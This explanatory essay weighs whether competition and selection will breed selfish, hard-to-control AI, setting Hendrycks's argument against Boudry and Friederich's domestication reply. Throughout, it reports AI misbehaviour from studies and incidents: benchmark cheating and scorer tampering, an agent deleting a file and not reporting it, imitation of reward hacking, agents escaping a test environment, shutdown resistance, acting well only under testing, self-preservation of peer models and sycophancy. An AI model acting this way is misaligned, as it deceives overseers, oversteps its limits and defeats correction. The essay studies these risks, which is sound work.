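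Models also act to preserve one another, according to University of California research reported by Fortune (2026). They did so more often when they had information that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the human impulse to protect loved ones and even strangers. Imitation is a natural explanation because saving another system does not obviously help a model finish its own task.

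Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of imitation in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only what the training text said about AI. Each version then chose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the model could design a successor loyal to its developers or one secretly loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often each version chose the unsafe action.

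| Training text | Questions on topics in the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1% of the training text. Each question had two answers, so guessing would give 50%, and the versions at 45% and 51% may have had little preference either way. The fall to 9% is much too large to be explained by guessing. The experiment shows that models pick up expectations about how an AI behaves. It doesn't test the whole mimicry channel, because all four versions were still trained on a great deal of text about how humans behave.

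The role-play explanation is therefore a good one, and it counts against the idea that these models have an animal's drive to survive. It is less reassuring about human control, because a model that plays a blackmailer while in charge of a real email account sends real threats. Boudry accepts that mimicry of deceptive people can be worrying, and one reader of Boudry's essay replied by citing the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment. According to Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves accept that AI has no wants of its own but argue that people can still reason about it as though it did.

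### Training compared with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training resembles evolution closely enough to go wrong in the same way. Developers shape a model's behaviour through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors, rather than writing the behaviour line by line. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also on the book's website, compares the outcome to a squirrel's instinct to hoard nuts. The squirrel has no plan to survive the winter and pass on its genes, but its ancestors survived because they hoarded, and an instinct was easier for evolution to produce than a brain that could plan. The instinct is crude, and studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover 70% or more of the nuts they bury.

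Natural selection gave humans a liking for sugar, sex and company, not a wish to spread their genes. Those likings led to children in the ancestral environment. People later invented sweets and contraception, which let them satisfy the same likings without the nutrition or the children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce such substitutes too, and they see an early example in chatbots that flatter users. The training data did not clearly distinguish helping people from pleasing them. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that mostly does what people want during training may stop doing so once it is smarter.

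These arguments predict that an AI will have goals nobody chose and that instrumental convergence will then give it a reason to resist correction, but not that it will want to dominate anyone. They challenge Zador and LeCun's statement that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set, because developers may not know how to set those goals.

There is a mathematical basis for the comparison. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, notes that under a few assumptions the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. The Price equation shows why. If the members of a population differ only slightly, their fitness changes with the trait roughly along a straight line of slope dw/dz, and Cov(w, z) is that slope times the variance of the trait. With faithful copying, this gives:

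Δz̄ ≈ (Var(z) / w̄) × dw/dz

The average trait moves toward higher fitness, and faster where the slope is steeper. Gradient descent moves a weight toward lower error by the same rule, with a step size that the developer sets.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) objects that natural selection and AI training act on different things. He argues that natural selection shapes a person's values only indirectly, by adjusting genes that build a brain, which then learns throughout life from its own rewards and mistakes. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Evolution does not intervene when a person is learning to care about the wrong things, whereas developers adjust the weights that produce a model's behaviour and can inspect the results and change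 course.

Pope therefore regards ancient and modern humans as separate "training runs" of a similar brain. People who use contraception grew up and learned their values in a world that had it. The usual account of contraception instead treats humans as one system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and that misbehaved in the modern one. To repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to create a learning process with no reference to human values, give it billions of times more computation than the process supervising it and leave it to run unchecked. Pope is more concerned about AI systems that choose their own training data, because models get their values mostly from data.

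Pope concludes that evolution should have no place in forecasts of AI development, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap", since the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. That reply is partly right, because evolution is still one example of an optimising process whose products came to care about something other than what it optimised for. But Pope has given a specific reason why the gap was so wide in evolution's case, and that reason does not apply to ordinary training. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* takes an intermediate position, proposing that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding than natural selection.

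Other critics deny that evolution failed with humans. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that intelligence enormously increased the human population. If clever species usually lost interest in reproducing, the historical record should contain traces of some that became intelligent and then died out, such as intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that built cities. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that people who want to pass on some of their traits to their children want almost exactly what natural selection favours.

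A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between the two sides, answers that the link between parental love and reproduction has weakened in industrial societies, because people have gained more ways to help those they love. On this view, the existence of eight billion humans shows that substitutes such as parental love worked while people had few alternatives. Birth rates have since fallen below replacement level in many rich countries. How well evolution did depends on the standard, since people have far more children than they would if they were indifferent to having them, but far fewer than they could. The stricter standard matters for human control, because a powerful AI that did roughly what people wanted could still refuse to let them correct it where it fell short.

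One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* would rather drop such analogies and study how AI systems behave. The experiment by Tice and colleagues offers some evidence of this kind. They gave all their models the same further training in helpfulness and safety, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary web text still chose the unsafe action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one also trained on text about well-behaved AI. Developers can evidently influence a model's dispositions a great deal, as Pope expects, but they didn't get exactly what they trained for in either case. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, whereas Soares's warning is about what happens when a system becomes much more capable.

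## The argument that competition selects for selfish AI

Suppose developers learn to give their models good dispositions. Hendrycks argues that people could still lose control, because some developers will take less care than others and the market will not necessarily favour the careful ones. The argument has six steps:

1. There will be many AI agents, with different goals and different limits on their conduct.
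2. Each new version will resemble earlier ones.
3. Competition among companies and among armies will decide which versions spread.
4. Agents with looser limits have more options, so they will usually do better and spread faster.
5. Competition will also push people to hand over more decisions to AI and to check fewer of them.
6. AI systems will increasingly design their successors, and people will lose influence over what later systems are like.

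The first three steps apply Lewontin's conditions, which AI development meets in their minimal form. The dispute is mostly about loose limits and delegation.

### Loose limits and delegation

Hendrycks imagines companies giving agents open-ended jobs, such as planning a marketing campaign, together with a rule such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes the rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". The two agents behave identically almost all the time. They differ only when breaking the law would be profitable and nobody is likely to notice, and then the second agent does better.

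The size of the loosely constrained agent's advantage depends on enforcement. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns $100,000 if it goes unnoticed, and regulators catch one case in ten. With a fine of $500,000, the shortcut earns $40,000 on average. With a fine of $1 million, it loses $10,000 on average, so an agent that weighs the risk correctly will obey the law too. On this reasoning, the loosely constrained agent always does at least as well as one that never breaks the law, and sometimes does better.

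That holds only if nobody reacts to the loose rule itself. A bank may refuse to use an agent that breaks the law when it expects to get away with it if the bank would have to pay the fine, and a customer may worry that the agent will cheat them too. An agent can then lose business for having an extra option, even if it never uses it.

Customers can react only if they can tell the two agents apart, and Hendrycks doubts that testing will always reveal the difference. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that changed how the engine ran during emissions tests, so the cars passed and then polluted more on the road. An AI agent that recognised a test could similarly behave well only while being tested. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because people inclined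 to them behave well when they might be caught.

Companies would delegate work to AI agents gradually. At first, people check an agent's work carefully. After months without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, so managers drop them. They then set vaguer tasks and give the agent a bank account, control over other agents and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back fall behind their competitors. An agent that is built into a company's daily operations is also harder to switch off, so it is likely to last longer.

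The pressure would be stronger in war. Hendrycks describes leaders who expect a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, but who are certain to lose the war if only the enemy uses them. They may take the risk. If both sides do, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%.

Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, and cites as evidence the shift from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could read and explain, to deep learning systems that even their developers do not fully understand. Developers accepted this loss of transparency because the newer systems performed better. The example shows that competition can lead developers to adopt systems they understand less well, but not that it favours agents that deceive or break rules.

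### What "selfish" means in the argument

Hendrycks calls the winning traits selfish, a word he uses to describe behaviour without implying intention. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene for killing the cubs would therefore spread more than a gene for sparing them, even though lions don't intend to spread their genes. Likewise, an AI system is selfish if it spreads at people's expense. It might do this by becoming hard to switch off, or by saying "ouch", which makes people hesitate to delete it. A system that does a job well and puts someone out of work also counts, even if it has no concept of humans. So does a system that helps other AI systems but not people, because it helps to spread information like its own.

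Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. Power looms would qualify as selfish because they spread at the expense of hand weavers, yet factory owners could always stop them. People would lose control only if competition favoured traits that make a system hard to correct, such as deception and resistance to shutdown. Hendrycks replies that many things that evolve, such as car designs, are not agents, whereas an AI agent can change its behaviour to get around an obstacle. This difference explains why selfishness would be more dangerous in AI than in looms, but not how often competition would favour deception over honest efficiency.

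### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed, and worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's offspring. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind such behaviour would fail between AI and people, or would lead AI systems to favour one another.

Kin selection spreads genes for helping relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition as a rule:

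rB > C

- r is the relatedness of the two animals, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.
- B is the number of extra offspring that the recipient has because of the help.
- C is the number of offspring that the helper gives up.

Under Hamilton's rule, a gene that leads an animal to raise an alarm and lose one offspring by doing so will spread if the animal's full siblings gain more than two offspring in total, or its cousins more than eight. Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, with the ratio of cost to benefit exceeding relatedness, but the conclusion still holds when this is corrected. Relatedness between people and AI is roughly zero, so no benefit to people would be large enough for selection to favour AI that helps them at a loss to itself. Identical copies of one model have a relatedness of 1, so the rule favours help between them whenever the recipient gains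 more than the helper loses. Lo and Zhao derive a condition of similar form for AI that helps people, but it depends on people rewarding the helpful systems and withholding rewards from the rest.

Reciprocity can lead animals to help non-relatives. In direct reciprocity, an animal helps another that is likely to return the favour. If the helper gives up 1 unit and the returned favour is worth 3, helping benefits it on average when the chance of getting the favour back is above one third. In indirect reciprocity, a helper earns a good reputation, and others then help it. Hendrycks expects both forms to lead AI systems to cooperate with people only while people have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens can do little for them, and AI systems far more capable than people might rarely cooperate with people for the same reason.

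Group selection favours groups whose members make sacrifices for one another. Darwin thought a tribe of such people would defeat most other tribes. But a group of AI systems would gain from including people only if people contributed something. Otherwise, AI-only groups would win. Competition between groups also breeds hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop but are vicious toward other troops.

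Hendrycks also argues against relying on more intelligent AI systems to reason their way to better morals. This would protect people only if moral truths exist and reason can find them, those truths are good for people, and AI systems act on them. He thinks each of these three conditions could hold but would not bet humanity's future on all of them. For example, an AI that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might decide that humans use too much space and energy and replace them with digital minds.

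These objections are strongest for AI systems that choose their own partners and control their own copying. Until systems do both, one that is useless to people is unlikely to spread, however well it cooperates with other machines.

Hendrycks recommends combining several countermeasures, since each has weaknesses. Developers could train AI to follow the decisions of a simulated parliament representing different moral views. They could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and use AI to inspect the inner workings of other AI. Cooperative AI systems could join people in resisting any system that tried to seize power, although such a coalition might turn against people. Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and to withhold rights from it for several decades. Finally, he urges companies and countries to cooperate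 to remove the competitive pressure that makes careful developers lose ground to careless ones.

### Cowen's objection and the models since

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in April 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution. Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen did not see how a string of verbal arguments justified that figure. Cowen asked for a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics have many, and suggested two things to include.

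One was that people will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. Cowen allowed that some people may want ruthless agents but doubted that everyone does, and said he does not look for ruthless employees himself. The other was that people can use principal-agent contracts, which economists study as a way to get good work from someone whose effort is hard to observe, usually by tying pay to results. Such a contract might get ideal work out of an AI that is indifferent to risk. A risk-averse AI will shirk somewhat, and people will stop investing in it if it shirks altogether.

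Such contracts work only if the AI values what people can pay and people can measure the results. As for pleasing people, Hendrycks had already listed being useful as a trait that helps AI spread, but he also listed appearing useful. Another objection is that Hendrycks treats people's deliberate choices as natural selection. Cowen reasonably asked for a model, and researchers have since built several.

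Harris has a result that bears directly on AI that pleases people. Suppose that the fitness of a self-designing program, which people set by allocating computing power, is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it:

f = f_C + f_D

Harris assumes that the two parts of fitness, capability and deception, evolve independently, and again assumes that fitness has a ceiling and that some copying is faithful. Evolution then drives both parts to their highest reachable values. If capability can add at most 10 and deception at most 2, the winners have a fitness of 12, while a perfectly capable but honest program has a fitness of 10. The size of a faithfully copied line with a fitness of 12, relative to the honest program's, grows by a factor of 1.2 in each generation, or about 38 over twenty generations.

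The result depends on deception increasing fitness. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough and cut off their computing power, deception would lower fitness and selection would work against it. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems communicate with each other or respond to what people do. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than on human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, though programs might still find ways to cheat on the task.

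In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model the choice between finishing a task and obeying a rule that conflicts with it. All the copies of an agent face the same situation, and some finish the task while the rest obey the rule. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy in that generation. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies, and the others leave none. Which action is rewarded is independent from one generation to the next, and the population is large enough that random variation in the share of copies taking each action can be ignored.

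Say the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and obedience in the other 20%. A single copy does best by always completing the task. But if every copy does so, the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards obedience, which takes five generations on average. If instead a share f of the copies complete the task, the line grows in the long run at the rate:

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

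Long-run growth is highest when f is 0.8, the same as the share of generations that reward the task. With two copies per success, a line divided 80 to 20 grows by about 21% per generation, while one divided equally stays the same size. Each copy in the faster-growing line succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Selection can therefore preserve rule-following even though following the rule lowers an individual copy's chance of success.

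This protection depends on the copies sharing the same fate, as they would if a regulator withdrew an entire model family. If a separate customer judges each copy, the line that always completes the task grows fastest. When the outcome is shared in half of the generations, the best share of copies completing the task is 88%. The rewards also depend only on what people notice. If an agent breaks a rule and nobody finds out, the customer still rewards the finished task, which is how "don't get caught" would enter the model.

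Selection favours agents that always put the task first when an automated scorer checks only whether they finished it. Brennan and colleagues apply this argument to the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The agents involved were scored only on capturing a hidden piece of text called a flag, and the intended route to the flag was closed for 30 to 40% of the targets. Their behaviour fits the argument, but Brennan and colleagues note that the incident does not establish how the agents acquired that behaviour.

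They also compare ways of building an agent that cares about both the task and the rule. If the designer fixes how much weight each gets, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule. Such an assistant would share a document it should never share if the request were urgent enough. An agent that learns from what people reward does not have this weakness, but later training can undo what it has learned. After 1,000 experiences in which people rewarded obedience, it takes another 1,000 that reward only the task before the agent breaks the rule at least half the time, but a first violation becomes more likely than not after only 37. An agent that gives recent experience more weight can reverse after as few as seven, however long its earlier training lasted.

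These results complicate Harris's advice. Replacing human judges with an automatic score removes the incentive to fool the judges, but if the score does not measure conduct, selection will favour agents that disregard how they behave.

### Whether breaking rules pays today

Some benchmarks reward cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited 1,518 attempts individually. Under ordinary conditions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. To cheat, they searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from the test system's files. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. The UK's AI Security Institute also reports cheating in all of its capability tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

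Anyone who picked a model by its pass rate in Kouremetis's test would therefore favour models that cheat. It is less clear how many buyers choose this way, or whether models that cheat on tests also serve customers badly enough to lose them. Developers and users can also discourage cheating. Strict instructions, including a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although they increased it in four models.

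In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

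OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are two of the most commercially successful developers, so the result appears to count against Hendrycks's argument that competition selects for selfish AI.

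But the Price equation needs both a trait and the number of copies, and Gray Swan measured only the trait, which is how much each model cheats. Leading developers may sell more because their models are more capable, and may also have more money to spend on preventing cheating, so low cheating could accompany high sales without causing them. A test for selection would compare models of similar ability and price to see whether those that cheat more gain or lose users. The rates also cover only the cheating that Gray Swan detected, so a model that recognised the test, as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests, could score well and still cheat elsewhere.

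Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. Only 7% of agents working alone broke this rule, but 33% did in the first round of an experiment with teams, before agents had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence given only to the teams, which told them that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 (44%) cheated.

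Examples of cheating had an even larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These experiments measure how agents respond to instructions and to one another. No developer or customer kept the cheating agents and discarded the honest ones, so the agents' conduct did not affect how many of each kind there were. One could instead treat each cheat as something that multiplies when agents imitate it. If selection favored successful cheats, accepted ones would attract many more imitators than rejected ones, but Vaid found that rejecting a teammate's cheat did little to prevent imitation. The agents seem to have imitated what they saw largely regardless of whether it worked. An experiment on selection would have to let people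 choose which agents to keep after seeing their results, and then count how many cheating agents remained.

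## The argument that people are the breeders

AI companies already select among their systems whenever they release one model and drop another. Boudry and Friederich base their answer to Hendrycks on this fact. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), they class AI systems as domesticated because people control their reproduction.

House cats meet this standard only in part, since most of them roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. AI systems meet it more clearly, because people decide which ones to build, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with small variations and competing against other models in the wild. Some developers use genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a program and keep the ones that do best, but people start and stop those too.

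Dog breeding shows that selection can be ruthless and still work against aggression. People usually kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding, and most breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich expect similar pressure on AI, because developers will try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or dominance-seeking.

### What breeders intend and what they get

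In *Selection by Man*, Darwin (1868) divided selection into three kinds. In methodical selection, a breeder tries to change a breed to meet a standard set in advance. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value most and destroy the others "without any thought of altering the breed". In natural selection, nobody chooses. *On the Origin of Species* gives the example of a man who keeps pointers, who gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those without wishing to change the breed. Over centuries, many owners doing the same will change it.

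Darwin thought unconscious selection shades into methodical selection and only extreme cases are clearly distinct. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026) describes all three kinds of selection as a continuum. It adds that people who preserve a trait they like also preserve others they did not choose.

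AI development covers much of this continuum. A company that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is selecting methodically. Customers are closer to the owners of pointers when they each pick the assistant they like best and so determine which assistants developers build on. Under unconscious selection, people choose every animal that breeds without choosing what the breed turns into, so they can control reproduction completely and still get something they did not want.

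Even deliberate breeding can have bad results. *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’* (2026), an article on dog welfare, describes extremely flat-faced dogs that may be unable to breathe, sleep or exercise properly because of the body shape that breeders selected.

### The charge against Hendrycks

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". Hendrycks uses Lewontin's minimal conditions, which dog breeding also meets, to show that natural selection acts on AI. He then relies on what blind selection usually produces to predict that AI will become selfish. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because he considers it of little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether the conditions hold, but they think it is decisive for which traits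 spread.

They find the same problem with the word "selfish". Breeders' taste already explains cocker spaniels' floppy ears and soft fur, though it is not strictly wrong to say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders into copying them by producing these traits. A domesticated AI system could be "selfish" in this sense, because it spreads well, without any tendency to put itself first.

The objection succeeds against the general inference that natural selection leads to selfishness. It is weaker against the rest of Hendrycks's argument, because breeders can choose a dangerous trait on purpose, and Hendrycks gives specific reasons why companies and armies under competitive pressure would pick agents with loose limits.

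Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe. Breeders have selected some dogs for aggression, and an American Bully XL can endanger even its owner. If an army developed the most lethal AI it could and controlled all copying of it, that AI would be domesticated in their sense but not safe.

Boudry argues in a shorter version of the paper that even hostile states would not want AI that pursued its own ends. They might want robots that kill chosen targets, but not robots that kill their makers. States do have this incentive, but so do owners of fighting dogs, and a breeder may find it hard to make a dog vicious to strangers without also making it dangerous at home.

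People can also control a contest without choosing the winners. Boudry and Friederich borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a robot factory, lets millions of robots fight for control of it, and allows the winners to reproduce. The army designed the contest, but nobody picks which robots are copied, so selection inside the wall is blind. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such selection would probably produce machines that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

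Real systems can fall between this and ordinary breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think some current techniques are moving toward ecosystem scenarios, and their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that these agents reproduce largely according to their scores on two sets of coding problems that people chose. That makes it still a breeder scenario. But a program scores the agents and copies them without a person having to check them first, so a trait that does not affect the scores could become common before anyone noticed.

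### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich also question whether competition makes technology more dangerous. Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, yet flying has become safer. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025.

Progress varies from year to year. In 2025 airlines operated 38.7 million flights and had eight fatal accidents, which killed 394 people on board. Two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for 77% of those deaths. The overall accident rate was 1.32 per million flights, better than in 2024 but slightly worse than the five-year average of 1.27.

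Boudry and Friederich credit better engineering, regulation and above all passengers' demand for safety with making flying safer. An airline that neglects safety risks its reputation and possibly its existence. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

But passengers cannot inspect an engine, so their preference for safety has little effect unless someone else finds out which airlines are safe. IATA runs a safety audit for this purpose. In 2025, airlines on the audit's register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and other airlines had 2.55. Part of the gap may be because safer airlines are more likely to join.

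An international treaty also obliges governments to investigate accidents, and airlines can learn from one another's crashes when governments publish the findings. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the treaty requires. The figure for Africa was 19%, and African airlines also had the highest accident rate in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights. A shortage of money could lead to both, so these figures do not prove that missing reports cause crashes.

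Boudry and Friederich's other example is nuclear power. Early critics expected competing operators to build cheap reactors quickly and neglect safety. Instead, they say, nuclear energy became one of the safest sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste. Apart from the technology itself, Boudry gives most of the credit to public fear of radiation, and he thinks the resulting rules are now so strict that they hold back a clean source of power. The record on weapons is more mixed. Some early civilian programmes helped states pursue a bomb, while in other cases suppliers offered civilian technology in return for a promise not to build one.

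Companies in both industries had strong outside reasons to be careful. Regulators could ground an aircraft or refuse to license a reactor, and courts could make a company pay damages. The two cases show that safety can improve under competition when companies face such pressure, but they provide little evidence about what competition would do without it.

Boudry and Friederich concede two ways in which AI may be harder to regulate, one of which is its range of uses. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known dangers, such as a loss of coolant that melts the reactor core, and can limit the spread of weapons by watching uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing. But general-purpose AI could help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power in a few hands or seize computing power for itself, and regulators may not foresee every danger. Boudry and Friederich reply that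 a wide range of uses will also bring a wide range of tests and rules, and that they see no reason why these would favour selfishness. This is a fair answer about selfishness, but regulators could still miss dangers unrelated to it.

The other difference is that engineers understand how a reactor or an aircraft works but often cannot explain or predict what a deep learning system will do. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders were in the same position for most of history, improving crops and animals without knowing what a gene was. They sometimes failed, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again. Growers can stop planting a bad potato, so the comparison is reassuring about AI only to the extent that people can withdraw a bad system as easily, before it has done much harm.

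### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object to the comparison with livestock because farmers select for traits such as milk yield and coat colour, which do not help an animal to escape. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, thousands of years of breeding made domestic animals easier to control. Developers instead select AI for cognitive ability, which the three scientists describe as "closing the very gap that enables human control". Greater cognitive ability could make AI better at deceiving people and avoiding their control.

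Boudry replies with the example of chess computers, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far surpass the best human players, yet they are no harder to switch off. Boudry concludes that a desire for self-preservation does not come with intelligence.

The chess example is weak because a chess program's calculations cover only chess. Developers now select agents for writing code, operating computers and working for long periods without supervision, which are the abilities a system would need to evade control. An agent can also resist shutdown without any desire to preserve itself, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did to finish its job.

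Farm animals are better evidence, and they support Müller and colleagues. Boudry observes that domesticated cattle, sheep and pigs still have a survival instinct, and that they kick and bleat in distress and fight slaughter unless stunned first. Farmers can still control these animals because the animals cannot outwit them. If cattle became cleverer than farmers, the farmers might soon lose control over the cattle's breeding.

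Boudry concludes instead that AI should have no trace of this instinct. He compares the ideal system to an animal in a Douglas Adams novel that was bred to want to be eaten and recommends cuts of its own meat to diners. Such a system would be safe to switch off. But people would then be relying on developers to get its dispositions right, as well as on human control over which systems reproduce.

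Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that usefulness and controllability conflict. For example, an agent that asks permission before each step gives people many chances to stop it but saves them little work. Customers who select agents for the work they save will tend to select ones that ask less often, even if no customer wants an agent that is hard to stop.

### Tests that miss rare failures

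Breeders judge animals by their phenotype, the body and behaviour they can observe, and for most of history they could not read genes. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI in the same way, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks on average. A developer who tries it on 10,000 typical tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tasks in a row without a failure, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones customers give it.

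The aviation industry measures its rare failures from experience. IATA can report one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and some of those flights crash. This method does not work for a disaster that must never happen.

However, Boudry and Friederich expect extensive red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. This can find a rare failure much sooner than running 300,000 ordinary tasks would. Researchers have also begun to examine what happens inside models, which would let people rely less on observing behaviour. But red-teaming covers only the situations that testers think of, and the methods for looking inside models are at an early stage.

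Müller and colleagues conclude that governments should not wait for certainty before acting. They cite the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle supports acting early, but it does not help estimate how likely such a failure is.

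### Many breeders with different aims

Another objection is that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights. Müller and colleagues point out that a company may select for docility, a platform for whatever holds users' attention, and an attacker for skill at breaking into computers. They compare the result to an ecosystem.

Boudry answers that domestication has normally worked through the separate and often unconscious decisions of thousands of people, as it did with medieval crops and dog breeds. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. If someone breeds AI for attacks or for addictiveness, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive.

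The argument is right about who is responsible, but it leaves open whether people as a whole can reverse what some of them have bred. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not the copies of an open model that others have downloaded. Differences in taste also don't prevent convergence where tastes are shared. Most people like praise, for example, and most platforms earn more when people stay longer.

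Müller and colleagues ask who controlled whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. Boudry calls it redundant to say that the plants controlled people, because people's preferences already explain the plants' traits, just as the breeders' taste explains the spaniel's traits without any appeal to its genes. But the examples still raise the practical question of whether people would still choose a trait once they saw the combined effect of their separate choices.

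Something like this happened with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind it, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had not intended this and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

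One cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI explained that the update's changes weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). It also said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The checks before release did not stop it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style but had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company released it because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one.

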